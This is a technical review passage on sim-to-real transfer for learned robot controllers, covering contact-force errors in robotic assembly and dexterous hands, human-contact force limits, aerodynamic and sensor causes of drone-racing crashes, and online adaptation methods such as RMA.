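Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues built a benchmark in which an arm assembles a small model of an electric drive, and simulated the same assembly in MuJoCo (*LABIT*, 2026). MuJoCo sets the softness of a contact through a time constant. They used 1 millisecond for steel, the shortest that MuJoCo normally accepts at their time step, and 16 milliseconds for plastic. For an effective mass of 5 kilograms, 16 milliseconds corresponds to a stiffness of roughly 20,000 newtons per meter, which is soft for a hard plastic part.

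Schempp and colleagues ran a hand-designed controller on the real arm and replayed its measured speeds in simulation, so differences in speed could not explain differences in force. The force profiles still differed, and they point to small errors in where each part sat and how the gripper held it. An error of a millimeter can change which surfaces touch first, and therefore the direction and size of the force. Because the controller was not learned, the mismatch is ordinary model error rather than a policy exploiting the simulator.

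Many simulators divide a part's complicated shape into simple pieces to find contacts quickly, and *QBIT* (2025) shows that the choice of pieces changes the calculated forces. Its simulated peg insertions reproduced the general trend of the real ones, but the smoothness of the force depended heavily on accurate contact and friction models.

*Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a robot finger tapped a flat surface three times in MuJoCo and on the real robot, with the same commands, starting position, controller gains and effort limit. The simulated and real forces typically differed by 5.3 newtons (root-mean-square). In delicate work, an error that large could use up all the force allowed. Possible causes include the contact model, flexible hardware and the actuators' response. The test covered only one finger and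 one sequence of taps.

### Assembly policies that could not feel the contact

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation to insert pegs and gears, then ran them on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. There, the peg policy also inserted electrical plugs, which were not part of its training. The policies received positions but no force readings. To discourage the policies from exploiting the simulator's contact solver, the team discarded training attempts in which parts overlapped by more than 1 millimeter.

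Tang and colleagues found that the main physical error was in the arm rather than the parts. The real joints had friction that the simulator lacked, and the arm's gravity compensation was imperfect, so the gripper stopped short of its targets. They corrected this by adding each new movement command to the previous target instead of to the gripper's current position. If the arm lags, the target keeps moving ahead until the controller pushes hard enough to overcome the friction. This reduced the error in a reaching test to about 2 millimeters.

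The same correction can produce large forces when a part gets stuck. Suppose a policy commands 1 millimeter of downward motion 60 times a second, through a controller with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, while the peg rests on the rim of the hole. If each command is measured from the gripper's current position, the force stays at 1 newton. If the commands accumulate, the target is 15 millimeters below the gripper after a quarter of a second, and the force is 15 newtons and rising. Tang and colleagues recognized this problem and developed a version that caps the accumulated command.

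The arm completed 100 of 120 insertions. Most failures occurred because the part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole. Both are consistent with high contact forces, but the paper reports no force measurements. Tang and colleagues suggest a stronger gripper to stop the slipping. That might raise the success rate, but it would also allow larger forces, because slipping limits how hard the arm can press on a part.

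Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) later reported in *FORGE* that the controller used to train IndustReal's policies could apply at most 3 newtons in simulation, while the settings used on the real arm allowed 15 newtons or more. A 3-newton limit was probably too low for the real arm, since *FORGE* allows for friction that cancels up to 5 newtons of commanded force. When Noseworthy and colleagues tested their own version of IndustReal on hardware, the peak force averaged 20 to 22 newtons, about seven times the simulated maximum. The ratio is approximate because their version differed from the original in several settings.

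The large forces therefore arose mainly because engineers made the controller stronger when they moved the policy to the robot, and a policy without force readings could not detect the change. Overly soft contact in simulation was not the main cause.

### Training with a force threshold

Noseworthy and colleagues gave their own policies force readings and a force threshold as inputs. In training, any force F above the threshold F_max lowered the reward by

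β · max(0, F − F_max)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The threshold varied between 5 and 10 newtons, so engineers can choose a value at deployment without retraining. Training also randomized friction and the controller's stiffness, along with a dead zone in which small commanded forces have no effect. The policy does not receive the stiffness as an input and has to judge from the measured force how far to move.

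The policies were tested on a Franka Panda with errors of up to 5 millimeters in the estimated position of the hole, gear peg or bolt. Each row below covers 45 real trials. The baseline has no force readings, force penalty or randomized dynamics.

| Task | Method | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| Peg insertion | Baseline | 64% | 11.8 N | 17.9 N |
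| Peg insertion | IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |
| Gear meshing | FORGE | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Gear meshing | Baseline | 69% | 11.7 N | 18.3 N |
| Gear meshing | IndustReal | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N |
| Nut threading | FORGE | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| Nut threading | Baseline | 40% | 10.5 N | 17.3 N |
| Nut threading | IndustReal | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

On the peg task, FORGE and IndustReal succeeded about equally often, but IndustReal's average peak force was 65% higher.

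FORGE reduced the forces, but its peaks still averaged 12.8 to 15.1 newtons, above every threshold used in training. When Noseworthy and colleagues write that the policy respects its threshold, they are referring mainly to the mean force, which was 5.5 newtons. That is good evidence of gentle handling, but the peak force can still break a brittle part.

The paper doesn't report peak forces from simulation, so it isn't clear whether the simulator underestimated them. The policy may have exceeded the threshold in training too, since doing so only reduced its reward. The 15 Hz command rate is another possible cause, since a policy that slow can correct a long push but not a sudden impact.

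Tests that removed one component at a time show which ones limited the force. On the peg task, removing the randomized dynamics hardly changed the forces, with an average peak of 13.1 newtons, and success rose slightly, to 91%. Without the force penalty, the average peak rose to 16.6 newtons with a medium-stiffness controller. With a low-stiffness controller it was 11.9 newtons, below the full method's peak, but only 64% of the insertions succeeded. A soft controller can thus limit force without special training, though it succeeds less often.

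Force readings mattered most when the controller's stiffness changed. In another 180 peg trials, Noseworthy and colleagues varied the stiffness across the training range and set the force threshold to 7.5 newtons. Policies with force readings kept the mean force consistently low. Without the readings, forces varied widely and often exceeded the threshold at higher stiffness. Randomization had exposed those policies to the whole range of controllers, but their inputs did not show which one was in use.

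Some tasks need a large force. A snap-fit buckle in the same study required 15 newtons to close. The robot started with a force threshold of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each failed attempt. In nine of ten trials, the buckle closed on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 newtons. In the other trial, it closed on the second attempt, at a threshold of 12.5, so the policy must have pushed harder than the threshold allowed.

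### Capping the commanded force

A more direct approach is to cap the force the controller can command. This works for slow pressing but not for impacts, because the arm's momentum produces force that the controller did not command. In the earlier example, the hard impact would reach 224 newtons even if the commanded force dropped to zero at first contact.

*FORGE-plus* (2026) found in simulation that contact forces reached about 1.5 times the force budget when a part entered the funnel-shaped opening, even though the commanded force was capped. For fragile parts with a budget of about 10 newtons, the average peak was 5.4 newtons when the robot picked up and inserted the part without trouble. When the robot had to recover from a disturbance, the average peak was 23 newtons and the highest was 48. A test that covers only undisturbed insertions would therefore miss the largest forces.

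*SHaRe-RL* (2025) lets the arm use large commands in free space and lowers the command limit once the sensor detects a force. Its analysis assumes that the next measured force equals the last commanded one. That is reasonable for steady pressing, but it doesn't account for the first few milliseconds of a fast impact.

The right force limit depends on the material. *From Documented Strengths to Force Limits* (2026) estimates a limit for each assembly from documents about the material's strength. An arm then pushed a nail into holes in acrylic and foam board, with a separate safety stop at 15 newtons. It succeeded in 9 of 13 trials. Only one successful run had a complete log, with a peak force of 9.6 newtons, so the paper presents the trials as a demonstration of feasibility.

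In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained entirely in simulation pulled a star-shaped peg out of its hole in all 20 hardware trials. The average peak force was 25.7 newtons, higher than that of any method in the FORGE comparison. A sturdy metal part would easily survive that force, but it is more than 10 newtons above the safety-stop limit in the acrylic and foam-board experiment.

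### Missing parts and immovable furniture

A dangerous force can go unnoticed in simulation even when the contact model is accurate. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes two UR5e arms that lift an industrial component together. If the arms pull apart or squeeze, the simulated component slips out of the grippers, whereas a real one could tear or be crushed. Training therefore ended an attempt whenever the distance between the grippers changed by more than 2 centimeters, which kept the simulated force below 30 newtons.

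The simulated grippers lacked a coupler, a small connecting piece on the real arms. With the coupler in place, a policy that met the 2-centimeter limit could still squeeze too hard. The team trained for another 200,000 steps with limits of 1.5 and 1 centimeters, and then saw no squeezing or tearing on the real robots. The paper gives no force measurements from the real robots, so the remaining margin is unknown.

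Distance is also an uncertain substitute for force. If 2 centimeters of squeeze produces 30 newtons, the combined stiffness is 1,500 newtons per meter. If the real arms and component were ten times as stiff, even the tighter limit of 1 centimeter would allow 150 newtons.

*Into My Arms* (2026) reports a different error on AIREC, a robot trained to move objects and people. The simulator fixed a wheelchair in place, and policies learned to push hard against it to help position the load. The same push would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The team enlarged the wheelchair's collision shape in simulation so that policies learned to stay farther away, which eliminated contact between the real robot and the chair.

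AIREC also has protective stops that halt it if its commanded torques or joint-position errors exceed their rated limits, or if its balance point leaves a 12-by-12-centimeter square. These stops were hard to reproduce in training because the simulator used an ideal PD controller, while the real robot used a series of impedance controllers whose exact equations the team did not know. As a result, the simulated and real torques differed substantially.

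### Lost success and broken limits on robot hands

Robot hands have become a standard test of sim-to-real transfer, as in OpenAI's 2019 work on a Rubik's Cube and the 2023 in-hand manipulation project DeXtreme. *UniBYD* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for hands with two, three and five fingers, starting from human demonstrations. A conventional planner moved the real arm to its starting position, then the learned policy took over at 20 Hz.

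The tasks had success rates above 95% in simulation. On the real robots, 93 of 150 trials (62%) succeeded. The two-fingered gripper succeeded in 26 of 50 trials, the three-fingered hand in 32 and the five-fingered hand in 35.

This drop of more than 30 percentage points is not a rate of constraint violations. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, argue that reliability counts as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to a reduction in hazards. Tian and colleagues list the causes of failure, which allows a rough separation:

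| Cause of failure | Share of all trials | Did the robot break a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand knocked the object over or out of place | 19% | Unknown, since the paper gives no forces |
| Object slipped from the hand | 9% | No sign of it |
| Arm or hand reached a joint limit | 7% | Yes, with an emergency stop |
| Fingers or object hit the table | 3% | Yes, with an emergency stop |

About 10% of all trials therefore ended in a clear violation. The figure would be 29% if every collision with the object had also exceeded a force limit, which is unlikely. Successful trials could also include violations, because a hand can lift a beaker while squeezing it too hard.

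The training reward gave the policy little reason to squeeze gently. One term pays for contact between the fingertips and the object:

r = exp(−1/(F + ε))

where F is the contact force and ε is a small constant. Tian and colleagues write that this term penalizes excessive impact forces, but the formula always pays more for a larger force. With ε near zero and F in newtons, the reward is 0.37 at a force of 1, 0.90 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. The extra reward for squeezing harder soon becomes small, but it never turns into a penalty.

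Another term penalizes mechanical power, the product of joint torque and joint speed. It discourages violent motion but not a crushing grip, because the penalty is zero when the fingers squeeze an object without moving.

### Does a penalty on joint bounds make a policy safe?

Tian and colleagues attribute part of the successful transfer to a boundary loss, an extra penalty during training. They write that it forces the policy to keep its outputs within safe joint limits, which makes the policy "inherently safe on the real robot". For each command component j, the loss is

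max(0, μⱼ − b)² + max(0, −μⱼ − b)²

where μⱼ is the average command that the policy would give and b is the boundary. The loss is zero inside the boundary and grows with the square of any excess.

A loss that penalizes commands outside a boundary discourages extreme commands, but other terms in the training objective can outweigh it. The loss also applies only during training, in simulated states. On the real robot, an unfamiliar state can lead the policy to output a command outside the boundary, and the loss is no longer active to stop it.

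A robot can also exceed its limits when every command is within bounds. In the paper, each policy action specifies a change, and many small permitted changes can add up to a large movement. The policy's inputs describe the wrist and the joints of the hand but not the arm joints, so a wrist movement that appears safe from those inputs can push an arm joint to the end of its range. Contact is a separate problem because a finger target well inside its joint range can be below the table surface.

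The hardware results contradict the claim, because 7% of the trials ended at a joint limit. The low-level emergency stop protected the robot in those trials. Software that checks every target against the arm's and hand's joint ranges before sending it would be a stronger safeguard than a training penalty, but preventing collisions would also require a model of the table.

### Contact with people

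Contact with people has different force limits from contact with parts. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO 10218-2 now includes the guidance on shared workspaces that ISO published in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on the onset of pain and sets them separately for each region of the body. For a hand or finger, the limit is 140 newtons for sustained contact, such as clamping, and 280 newtons for a brief impact. For sustained contact with the face, it is 65 newtons. The document also limits pressure, which a sharp tool can exceed at a much smaller force.

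The impact formula gives a rough idea of what these limits allow. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hits a hand that is resting on a table and has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter. At 0.1 meters per second, the peak force is 61 newtons. At 0.5 meters per second, it is 306 newtons, which exceeds the limit for a brief impact. If the hand stays trapped, the controller keeps pressing the arm against it, and the lower limit for sustained contact applies.

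IndustReal, FORGE and UniBYD were not tested against these limits. FORGE's forces of 13 to 15 newtons are far below the limit for a hand, but the arm produced them while making small movements close to a fixed part. They don't show what would happen if the arm hit someone while moving toward the part at full speed.

*ContactRL* (2025) describes a policy that hands small objects to people. A safety filter adjusts the policy's commands to limit the contact force, and in hardware trials the force stayed below 10 newtons, which the paper describes as within human comfort limits. The filter also suppressed small corrections near the target, so the robot positioned itself slightly less accurately. A force below 10 newtons is well under the standard's limits for a hand, but a compliance test would also have to measure pressure and cover the other ways the arm could hit or trap a person.

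## Aerodynamic errors and crashes of learned drone controllers

A drone touches nothing in normal flight, so its simulator doesn't need the contact models that cause trouble for robot arms and legged robots. But if the rotors can't produce the thrust the drone needs, it loses height or tips over, and at racing speed it can hit an obstacle within a fraction of a second.

A quadrotor, the most common type, has four propellers that all push along the same axis. It moves sideways by tilting, and it tilts by speeding up the rotors on one side and slowing those on the other. The same four motors therefore have to provide both lift and balance. The simplest simulators compute each rotor's thrust as

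f = cΩ²

where Ω is the rotor's speed and c is a constant that engineers measure on a test stand in still air. These simulators may also assume that the motors reach any commanded speed at once, however full the battery is.

### A steep turn on a low battery

Suppose a drone's maximum thrust is 2.5 times its weight when the battery is full, at 16.8 volts. In a level turn, the vertical part of the thrust has to equal the weight, so at bank angle φ the drone needs a total thrust of 1/cos φ times its weight. At 60 degrees this is twice its weight, which leaves a reserve of 0.5 times its weight.

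If rotor speed scales with voltage, thrust scales with voltage squared. A drone whose maximum thrust is 2.5 times its weight at 16.8 volts can produce only 2.5 × (14.0/16.8)², or 1.74 times its weight, at 14.0 volts. If the policy banks at 60 degrees, as it did in simulation, full thrust supports only 87% of the drone's weight. The drone accelerates downward at 1.3 m/s² and drops about 65 centimeters in the first second. If it was aiming for the center of a gate 1.5 meters high, its center is then 10 centimeters from the lower edge, and its propellers hit the frame.

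The drone also has less control over its attitude at lower voltage. On a full battery, each rotor supplies thrust of 0.5 times the drone's weight and could supply 0.625. To roll, the controller can add 0.125 to each rotor on one side and subtract 0.125 from each rotor on the other without changing the total thrust. At 14.0 volts, all four rotors are already at their maximum of 0.434 times the drone's weight. Producing the same rolling torque now requires cutting two rotors by 0.25 each, which lowers the total thrust to 1.24 times the weight. If the controller keeps the total thrust at its maximum instead, it can't roll the drone.

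### Drag, downwash, ground effect and motor lag

Drag uses up the same reserve. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for a Delft University of Technology racing drone, with one drag term that grows with speed and another that grows with speed squared. The team added the second term after collecting data at higher speeds. With their coefficients, the squared term for sideways motion is 1.5 m/s² at 10 meters per second and 9.4 m/s² at 25, where it nearly equals the drone's weight. Extra drag equal to the drone's weight would raise the thrust needed for the 60-degree turn from 2.0 to 2.24 times the weight, which is √(1² + 1.73² + 1²) for the upward, sideways and forward forces. That would remove about half of the reserve, even on a full battery.

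Thrust also depends on the air flowing through the propellers. When that air is already moving downward, it meets the blades at a smaller angle, and they produce less lift. This happens when the drone climbs quickly or flies through another drone's downwash. By MonoRace's thrust formula, a downward flow of 8 meters per second reduces thrust by about 10% when the rotors turn at hovering speed. A hovering drone of this size pushes air through its own propellers at roughly the same speed. If the flow reaches only two of the four rotors, the drone also tips. In fast forward flight, the wake of the front rotors can reach the rear ones, which then have to spin faster to hold the nose down. MonoRace's formula uses only the drone's own velocity and average rotor speed, so it covers climbing but not another drone's wake or differences between front and rear rotors.

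Near the ground, a rotor produces more lift because the air below it can't escape freely. The Cheeseman–Bennett formula, a standard approximation for a single rotor, multiplies thrust by

1/(1 − (R/4z)²)

where R is the propeller's radius and z is its height. For a racing drone with a radius of about 6 centimeters, the gain is about 7% at a height of 6 centimeters and less than 2% at 12. Ground effect therefore matters mainly during takeoff and landing, or when one side of the drone passes low over an edge and gets more lift than the other.

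Motor lag delays every correction. A common model is

dω/dt = (ω_c − ω)/τ

where ω is the rotor's speed, ω_c the commanded speed and τ the time in which the rotor completes 63% of a change. Suppose a drone is rolling at 10 radians per second and its rotors can slow the roll at 100 rad/s². With instant motors, it turns another 29 degrees before it stops. If the braking torque builds up with a τ of 40 milliseconds, it turns 47 degrees. (Lag also uses up a feedback loop's delay margin, as latency does.)

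### Commanding rotor thrusts or body rates

A policy can command each rotor's thrust directly, or it can command the total thrust and three turning rates, called body rates, and leave the individual rotors to a low-level controller that reads the gyroscope. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) tested which choice is less affected by errors in the simulator. They trained ten policies of each kind, all issuing 50 commands per second, along with a third kind that commands velocities.

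In a simulator identical to the one used in training, rotor-thrust and body-rate policies performed about equally well. On the hardest racing trajectory, which reaches 14 meters per second, the average position error was 9 centimeters for rotor-thrust policies and 12 for body-rate ones. The team then tested policies trained with randomized mass, inertia and drag in a simulator with more accurate aerodynamics and an added delay of 20 milliseconds. On each of the four most aggressive trajectories, at least one of the ten rotor-thrust policies crashed. No body-rate policy crashed, and the error of the body-rate policies on the hardest trajectory rose only to 15 centimeters.

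The low-level controller probably explains the difference. If a propeller produces less thrust than expected, the drone starts to rotate, and a controller that reads the gyroscope can correct this before the policy's next command. A policy that commands rotor thrusts has to make the correction itself, after the delay. A conventional controller that planned rotor thrusts by optimization also crashed on two of the four trajectories, so the weakness isn't specific to learned policies.

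All of these crashes happened in simulation. On the real drone, the wireless link added 60 milliseconds of latency, so the team did not fly the rotor-thrust policies. The body-rate policies flew at more than 45 kilometers per hour, but their average error on a real racing trajectory was 53 centimeters. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to changing battery voltage, an imperfect model of motor thrust and uneven mass.

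Other work shows that policies can command motors directly on real drones. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) transferred such policies to several quadrotors, though only for stabilization at low speed. MonoRace's later policy commands the motors while the drone flies at up to 28 meters per second. It runs on the drone's own flight controller 500 times per second, so it can react far sooner than a policy that sends 50 commands per second over a wireless link.

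Direct motor control also removes one source of modeling error. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) argues that a motor's response is generally easier to model than a low-level controller's complicated behavior. The case for body rates in the 2022 benchmark therefore seems to depend heavily on latency and command rate.

### Residual models on the Swift racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a University of Zurich drone that raced three human champions on a course of seven gates. Swift's policy commands total thrust and body rates. The team fitted the simulator's aerodynamic forces to real flights on the racetrack. The simulator also computes the battery's voltage from the power the motors draw, then uses that voltage to calculate how fast each rotor turns for a given command.

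The team also reproduced the drone's low-level controller, including its behavior when a motor saturates. The controller then scales down all the motor signals to preserve the body rates. In the low-battery example, a drone with this controller would keep rolling and lose height.

These equations still left errors, so the team added residual models:

1. It trained a policy in simulation.
2. The policy flew three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position.
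3. The team compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and with the position estimates from the drone's camera.
4. It added the differences to the simulator and continued training the policy there.

The flight dynamics model corrects the drone's acceleration using the five most similar moments in the recordings. It can't extrapolate, so if the drone enters a turn much faster than it did in the recordings, the correction still comes from the slower turns. The team treated the camera errors as random because they varied from run to run, and drew a new plausible sequence of them for each simulated flight.

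Swift won 15 of 25 races and lost eight (32%) after collisions, four with its opponent and four with a gate. It lost the other two because it was slower. The paper doesn't identify whether errors in the flight model, the position estimate or something else caused the gate collisions. The policy had no information about the other drone. One of the pilots, Alex Vanover, said he could feel the turbulence when he flew close to Swift, but the team did not measure how the turbulence affected either drone. Guido de Croon of the Delft group listed wind, changing light and other drones among the problems that Swift would still have to solve, according to a summary of his comment in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

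Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's residual models with domain randomization only in simulation. When the simulation included either accurate aerodynamics or realistic camera errors, a policy trained with randomization failed to complete a single lap, while Swift's policy completed the track with slightly longer lap times. They acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because only Swift had used real flight data. The other methods got further when given the same model of camera errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

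### Randomization on two sizes of drone

Evidence from real drones is more favorable to randomization. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. It fitted each simulator to manual flights of the real drone, then either left the parameters fixed or varied them all by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. It also trained one general policy on parameter ranges wide enough to cover both drones. All the policies commanded the motors directly and used positions from a motion-capture system, so camera errors did not affect the results.

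Each policy flew three times for 12 seconds around a figure-eight track with 1.5-meter gates. The battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty for the third. In the table, the figures in parentheses come from simulated flights with the same starting conditions:

| Randomization | Gates passed, 3-inch | Mean speed, 3-inch (m/s) | Gates passed, 5-inch | Mean speed, 5-inch (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
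| None | 5–7 (46) | 6.5 (8.8) | 8–13 (59–60) | 7.3 (11.3) |
| 10% | 38–39 (46) | 7.1 (8.5) | 46–47 (58) | 8.7 (10.5) |
| 20% | 35–36 (43) | 6.5 (7.6) | 48–49 (58) | 8.1 (10.0) |
| 30% | 37 (41) | 6.4 (6.9) | 41–42 (48) | 7.0 (8.0) |
| General policy | 31 (42) | 6.4 (8.6) | 46 (53) | 7.8 (9.1) |

When flown by policies trained without randomization, both real drones soon stopped passing through the gates. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the same policies had crashed only 0.6% of the time on the 3-inch drone and 2.0% on the 5-inch drone, so the simulation results gave little indication of this failure. Both policies failed on the first flight, so an empty battery can't be the main reason.

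The policies trained with randomization handled the low battery well. With 10% randomization, the 3-inch drone's mean speed fell by about 1% between the first and third flights, and its top speed by 5%.

Increasing randomization from 10% to 30% reduced mean speed in real flight by about 10% on the 3-inch drone and 19% on the 5-inch drone. However, the 5-inch drone passed slightly more gates with 20% randomization than with 10%, even though it flew more slowly, because it took a shorter path.

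The result without randomization differs from the one on ANYmal, where a carefully fitted simulator was enough for walking. The drone's simulator had cruder drag equations, and the policies flew close to the limits of the motors. The paper tested only one trained policy per setting on each drone, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance in training. It also counts gates rather than collisions, so the failures without randomization are evidence of lost accuracy, which would lead to crashes on a course with obstacles.

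### Crashes at the Abu Dhabi race

MonoRace used the same approach without motion capture. Its drone located itself with one camera and an IMU, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. In April 2025, the drone won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and then a knockout tournament against human champions. Each run was two laps of an 11-gate course. In the tournament's final, neither the drone nor the human pilot recorded a finishing time.

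The team named its policies after their best times. M23, which took about 23 seconds, had the highest success rate, completing 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). M17, which took about 17 seconds, succeeded in five of seven. Seven flights are too few to show that M17 was less reliable, since its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 92%.

Sensor errors rather than aerodynamics caused both of M17's crashes. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, making its readings badly wrong. The software that estimates the drone's position adds up these readings, so the error grows quickly. If the reading is off by 22 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the estimated speed is off by 2.2 meters per second. Unless the camera corrects the estimate, the position error reaches about 77 centimeters after another 0.3 seconds, more than half the width of a gate. An error that large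 can make the drone hit the gate's frame even if the policy flies as it did in simulation.

Bahnam and colleagues solved this by having the software use the flight model's predicted acceleration whenever the measured value differs from it by more than 22 m/s². M17 crashed in two of four flights without this correction and in none of three with it. That is a small number of flights, but when the team applied the correction to the log of a crash, the estimated path led into the gate that the drone had hit. The correction also makes the aerodynamic model more important, because any error in its drag or thrust now affects the position estimate during the hardest turns.

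Other crashes had different causes. Loose camera cables picked up interference that corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights, two of which ended in crashes. In a separate four-drone race, MonoRace's drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it because it could not detect other drones.

For comparison with the real flights, the team ran each policy through 100 simulated flights with 30% randomization, and about 90% of the flights succeeded for every policy. Simulated times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were much less useful because the simulator didn't reproduce the vision system's errors.

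The measured forces on the fastest lap sometimes differed from the flight model's predictions by more than 30%, yet the drone completed the lap. The team presents this as evidence for wide randomization. It shows that the policy could survive such errors, but a single lap, chosen because it was the fastest successful one, can't show how often errors of that size cause a crash.

All of the policies also trained with gates smaller than the real ones, which taught them to stay away from the edges and gave them a margin that didn't come from varying the physics. M23 trained with smaller gates than M16, the fastest policy, and with a much lower maximum-speed setting than M17. M23's better record therefore can't be credited to randomization alone.

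### Obstacle clearance at low speed

Most racing studies count crashes or gates. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) measured how far a drone entered a forbidden area. Their policy commands total thrust and body rates to fly around cylinders about 70 centimeters in radius, at no more than 1 meter per second. They trained it with a primal-dual method, as on the Go1, using a safety cost that depends mainly on the drone's closest approach to an obstacle.

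The training simulator had no drag, and the drone reached any commanded body rate within one 30-millisecond step. The team then ran the policy through 100 trajectories in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with PX4, the flight software used on the real drone. The deepest incursion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 millimeters in the training simulator and 18.8 millimeters in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 millimeters.

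Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues think noise and the low-level controller's response are the likely causes. Aerodynamic errors are less plausible at such low speeds. A drone moving at 1 meter per second covers the worst-case distance in about a tenth of a second, so a short lag at the start of a turn could account for much of that distance.

Some of the risk was already present in the training simulator, where the safety cost on these trajectories averaged 0.67, compared with the 0.35 allowed in training. This may be because the test routes passed closer to obstacles than the training routes did. In Gazebo, the average was 0.86.

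The real drone repeated a tenth of the test cases, or ten flights if each case was one trajectory, and never entered an obstacle. Ten flights are too few to rule out frequent violations, because a drone that entered an obstacle in 26% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing ten without entering one. The real drone's safety cost was 0.84, almost the same as in Gazebo, which suggests that it flew about as close to the obstacles in both settings.

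On a separate real course with 12 legs, the drone stayed clear of obstacles on 11 but entered one by up to 8 centimeters on the other. This violation was nearly as deep as the worst one in Gazebo. The drone flew all 12 legs as one continuous circuit around the same obstacles, so the legs provide less information than 12 independent flights would.

The obstacles existed only in the policy's inputs, and physical objects only roughly matched them, so an incursion didn't necessarily mean a collision. But the team measured clearance from the drone's center of mass, and a real drone's propellers extend well beyond that point, so they can hit an obstacle even when the measured clearance is positive. The simplest protection is to enlarge the obstacles in the policy's inputs by the drone's half-width plus the largest error seen in testing. The team suggests enlarging them to cover the gap between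 simulators.

### Crashes prevented and speed given up

Policies trained with system identification alone lost no speed in training, but they failed in all six real flights on the two Delft drones. Adding 10% randomization kept both drones on course and lowered simulated speed by only 4% on the 3-inch drone and 7% on the 5-inch drone. At 30%, the simulated losses were 22% and 29%. For these drones, most of the benefit therefore came from the first 10%, although a drone whose model fits less well would need a wider range. The general policy, which was trained with a very wide range, passed about 20% fewer gates on the 3-inch drone than the policy with 10% randomization.

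Swift avoided that loss by training its policy with residual models instead of randomized dynamics. This required a motion-capture system and real flights on the same track, and the models' corrections may not be accurate on another track or after a change of propellers. MonoRace had no motion capture and its hardware was repaired between flights, so randomization was more practical.

The crash records don't show which method is safer. Swift lost four of 25 races to gate collisions and M23 failed in five of 43 flights, but Swift was racing opponents, while M23 was a deliberately cautious policy. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's failures to hardware or development problems. Wider parameter ranges or a better drag model would not prevent crashes caused by a loose cable or a saturated accelerometer. To prepare a policy for such problems, the simulator has to include the position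 estimator and its faults, as Swift's did for camera drift.

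## Adaptation with data from the real robot

Engineers finish randomization and offline fitting before the policy runs on the robot. If someone later straps a load to the robot's back or a motor weakens, a fixed policy has only the safety margin it gained in training. Online adaptation uses data from the running robot and comes in three forms. The first estimates physical parameters, such as mass or friction, and gives them to the policy as inputs. The second condenses recent motion into a short summary with no direct physical meaning. The third, which is the slowest, corrects the simulator with recordings of real runs and retrains the policy in it.

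### Estimating parameters while the robot moves

In *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017), Yu, Tan and colleagues trained two networks entirely in simulation. The first, a "universal" policy, received the true dynamics parameters as extra inputs, so it could learn a different behavior for each set of values. The second estimated those parameters from the last three time steps of motion and commands. After training, the policy used these estimates in place of the true values.

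At first, the policy performed much worse with estimated parameters than with the true ones. The estimator had trained only on motion from a policy that was using the true parameters. A wrong estimate led the policy to issue a command suited to different dynamics, and the resulting motion was unlike the training data, which made the next estimate worse. Yu and colleagues fixed this by adding training runs in which the policy used the estimator's mistaken values, and labeling those runs with the true values. After three to five rounds of this, the policy did almost as well with estimates as with true values.

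In one test, a simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track whose friction changed between 20 and 30 meters from the start. The policy performed about as well with estimated friction as with true friction, and worse when its friction input stayed at the old value. But an accurate estimate helps only if the policy has learned a good response to it. Although training covered friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, the policy hopped well only above about 0.6, even when given the true value.

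### Rapid Motor Adaptation on the A1

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design on a real robot, the 12-kilogram Unitree A1 quadruped. Its method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, infers an eight-number summary of the physical parameters instead of the parameters themselves. Different combinations of parameters can affect the robot's motion in the same way, so the summary only has to lead to the right response.

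Both phases of training took place in simulation:

1. The simulator supplied 17 numbers: the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the ground friction and the terrain height. One network compressed them into eight, and the policy used those eight along with the robot's state and its previous command. Reinforcement learning trained both networks together.
2. A real robot can't measure the 17 numbers, so an adaptation network learned to reproduce the eight from the last 0.5 seconds of states and commands. The policy walked with this network's estimates, which were random at the start, so the training data included the effects of bad estimates.

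On the robot, the policy sends 100 commands per second, and the adaptation network updates its estimate ten times per second.

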